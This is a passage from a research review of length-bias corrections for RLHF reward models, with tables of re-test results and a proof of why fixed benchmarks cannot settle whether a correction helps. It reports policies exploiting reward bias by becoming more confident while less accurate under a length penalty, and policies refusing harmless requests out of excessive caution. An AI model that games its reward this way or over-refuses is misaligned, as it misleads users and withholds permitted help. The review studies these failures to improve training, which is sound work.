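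A reward model's accuracy gives some indication of how training will turn out. In the most systematic test that Lamparth and colleagues found, researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. But reward models of similar accuracy led to substantially different results, and corrections for length often change accuracy by less than a point. Accuracy can therefore help a developer reject a bad reward model, but it is too coarse a measure for choosing between two length corrections.

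The length-controlled win rate comes closer to measuring quality, but it still depends partly on length. A corrected reward model that selects shorter answers may therefore win or lose a close comparison only because of their length.

### Two corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues ran the same test on the local-regression calibration from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* and on direction removal, the method of Fein and colleagues. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 grade-school mathematics problems. Each of five reward models then picked the answer it scored highest for each prompt, with and without each correction. The researchers had fitted both corrections on other prompts.

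On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. The results were different within prompts, which matters because best-of-n sampling compares only answers to the same prompt. The first three columns of figures show within-prompt correlations, and the last two show length-controlled win rates for answers chosen with the correction against those chosen without it.

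| Reward model | Original | Calibrated | Direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

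After calibration, all four newer reward models tended to give higher scores to shorter answers to the same prompt, and for three of them the correlation between length and score was stronger than before. Direction removal brought every correlation closer to zero, but it had an advantage in this test because its developers estimate the direction from long and short answers to the same prompt.

Differences between prompts can explain how calibration removes the correlation between length and score in the pooled data but creates one within prompts. Suppose each unit of log length adds 0.20 to the score within a prompt, while prompts whose answers average one unit longer have average scores 0.60 higher. If half the variation in length is between prompts, the pooled slope is 0.40. Subtracting 0.40 per unit leaves a slope of −0.20 within prompts and +0.20 between them. These cancel in the pooled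 data, but best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, so only the −0.20 slope affects which answer is selected.

On the mathematics problems, the error went the other way. After calibration, all five within-prompt correlations were positive, and those for the four newer models were farther from zero than before. For the AllenAI model, the correlation rose from 0.030 to 0.146, and the share of chosen answers that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Calibration must have added reward for length on these problems. This would happen if prompts with longer answers had lower scores, probably because harder problems lead to longer solutions that are more often wrong.

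The effects on quality were small. Calibration's win rates were all within two points of even, so the test is much stronger evidence that calibration missed the relevant correlation than that it made answers worse. Direction removal raised the win rate for four models by 1.5 to 4.4 points. Its small average gain on mathematics came almost entirely from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4% correct. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

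The AllenAI result suggests that neither correlation nor accuracy reliably shows whether an edit improves a model's choices. Direction removal nearly eliminated this model's within-prompt correlation, but the judge preferred the answers the model had chosen before the edit. On RewardBench 2, removing a verbosity direction built from mathematics solutions had lowered the model's accuracy by 1.9 points. The same edit had lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by 2.2 points, yet DeBERTa's choices on AlpacaEval improved the most.

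The re-test has limits. Three of its authors, including Lamparth and Fein, also developed direction removal. The re-test used calibration at its default strength, although calibration's developers describe how to adjust this. A weaker setting would probably have reduced the overcorrection on AlpacaEval, but it would not have helped the AllenAI model on mathematics, where calibration made a positive correlation stronger. Lamparth and colleagues recommend subtracting each prompt's average before applying such corrections, but the re-test used calibration as published. All the answers came from a single model with a billion parameters.

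The re-test results may be consistent with the gains that *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports after DPO. Both reward models in its DPO experiments came from a group of eight that had shown strong length bias, and calibration helped most where the bias was strongest. Four of the five models in the re-test had much less bias to remove. However, calibration barely improved the choices of DeBERTa, which had the strongest length bias in the re-test.

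### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a length penalty in reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each setting had four runs of 600 steps. They then tested the trained policies on TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On TriviaQA, the policies also had to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct.

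| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the stronger penalty, the policies wrote shorter responses, gave more wrong answers and were more confident in them. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the starting values, so the penalty caused these changes. The changes in the sycophancy measure, shown in the last row, were not statistically significant.

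Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting for one unwanted attribute leads the policy to exploit another. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that reward models already tend to prefer confident statements to hedged ones. The covariance forecast also predicts this substitution, since penalizing length should increase any attribute correlated with short responses.

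The experiment supports only part of this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Sounding more confident doesn't make an answer wrong, so something else must have lowered accuracy. The researchers consider it unlikely that the policies refused more questions, but they did not measure this. They also did not check whether the reward model gave higher scores to responses that stated more confidence. To test this, they suggest a within-prompt regression of reward on confidence that controls for length, which would be a hedonic regression.

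The harm also depends on the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, responses grew by only 12 tokens, partly because training cut them off at 256, so there was little extra length to remove. At λ = 4, responses ended up about as long as they were at the start, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were within the margin of error. At λ = 8, the penalty pushed responses well below their original length and did clear damage, but the size of that damage is uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

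Lamparth and colleagues also describe an experiment by Miao and colleagues that found a different side effect. A judge's ratings of three policies trained with a fixed length penalty still declined late in training, and the policies had begun to refuse harmless requests out of excessive caution. The evidence consists of examples, with no measured comparison to policies trained without the penalty.

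### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

A benchmark developer might respond by adding tests for confidence and refusals. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these tests can't guarantee a correct verdict as long as the benchmark scores a fixed set of responses, even if it includes the true quality of every response.

In the proof, the reward model's score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and only quality has real value. The correction removes length from the sum. The three attributes are uncorrelated in the test set, so the correction looks perfect: the coefficient on length falls to zero and the other two stay the same. The proof then covers four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in their responses.

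| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each change is measured from the policy optimized for the original reward to the one optimized for the corrected reward, at β = 1. It equals the negative of the attribute's covariance with length, divided by β. All four rows have the same reward model, correction and benchmark results, but the outcomes range from success to harm because the policies write different kinds of responses.

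The proof uses positive correlations between length and confidence, so confidence falls in its second and third cases. The table reverses the sign to match the training experiment. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as redirection, so their category of substitution is broader than its name suggests. It includes falls in unwarranted confidence, which would usually be welcome.

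The theorem shows that the same benchmark scores are compatible with different outcomes, but it does not show that every outcome is equally likely, so the scores can still be useful. There is also an exception when the test responses come from the starting policy and β is known. An analyst can then reweight the responses by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimized policy will write, although this becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

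The result also depends on whether the policies are compared at the same β or at the same KL divergence from the starting point. In the earlier example of omitted quality, the reward model gives a weight of 0.40 to length and 0.80 to quality, and the two have a correlation of 0.50. Assume normally distributed attributes and β = 1 for both policies. Optimization then raises average quality by 1.00 under the original reward but by only 0.80 once the correction removes the 0.40. By the definitions above this is overcorrection, even though the correction removed only the reward for length. The original reward did better because it moved the policy further from its starting point and longer responses tended to be better. If both policies instead have the same KL divergence, the corrected reward raises average quality by 1.06, compared with 1.00 for the original.

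Because corrections change the scale of the reward, Lamparth and colleagues recommend either reporting the spread of the scores before and after correction or rescaling the corrected reward to its original spread. In this example, rescaling makes the two divergences equal.

### What evidence would separate the outcomes

A second theorem in the same paper identifies evidence that is sufficient to judge a correction. The developer optimizes one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then measures the change in true quality and in every other unwanted attribute. If the other attributes stay the same, the correction succeeded if quality rose and overcorrected if quality fell. If another unwanted attribute changes, the outcome is success with a side effect if quality rose and substitution if it did not.

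In practice nobody can measure every attribute or observe true quality directly. Lamparth and colleagues therefore suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria. They also recommend testing on at least two starting policies from different model families. Developers who follow this advice can rule out substitution only among the attributes they measured.

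If quality falls, the developer can try weaker versions of the correction. If quality improves at half strength, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction may be removing a real sign of quality.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none that reported all the necessary evidence.

| Evidence | Number of works |
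|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the measurements could not exclude substitution | 12 |
| No isolated measurement of the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

Two of the five methods in the first row are those from the re-test, and they also did well in other settings. Another method added a length penalty to DPO for summarization. In one setting, its win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries fell from about 56% to 45%, although each figure came from a single training run.

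The second row includes ODIN, FiMi-RM and the rewriting method of Kim and colleagues. They are there because measurements are missing, not because there is evidence of harm. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the policy's responses. One tracked refusals and found that its corrected reward model chose refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often.

### Corrections that improved the policy

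Several methods have improved quality after optimization. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* provides the most useful comparison. It tested four reward models with the same data and starting policies. The figures are length-controlled win rates against the starting policy.

| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen | Best-of-8, Gemma | DPO, Qwen | DPO, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
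| Ordinary | 68.3% | 62.9% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| Fixed penalty | 69.2% | 62.7% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| ODIN | 71.4% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 66.7% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

FiMi-RM did best in all four columns and also had the highest raw win rates. Its preference accuracy barely differed from the ordinary model's, so that measure would have given little reason to choose it.

The policies trained with DPO were also tested on two benchmarks that the correction did not target. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, FiMi-RM raised the Qwen policy's score from 4.44 to 4.82 and the Gemma policy's from 3.53 to 3.99. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, both policies gained 1.6 points. These results make a hidden loss of general ability less likely, though the benchmarks don't measure confidence or sycophancy. FiMi-RM's developers ran the comparison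 themselves and reported no variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, DPO with uncorrected rewards lowered one Gemma policy's average on eight standard benchmarks from 63.7 to 55.3. Calibration and a fixed penalty each recovered part of the loss. But the average could hide a decline on one benchmark, like the fall in mathematics accuracy that the re-test found for the AllenAI model.

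The evidence supports some correction for a reward model with a strong length bias. The case is weaker for newer models, whose developers have already tried to remove the bias. In the re-test, direction removal produced small gains for three of the four models and a loss for the fourth, so a developer would need to test the correction on the particular reward model and policy before relying on it.
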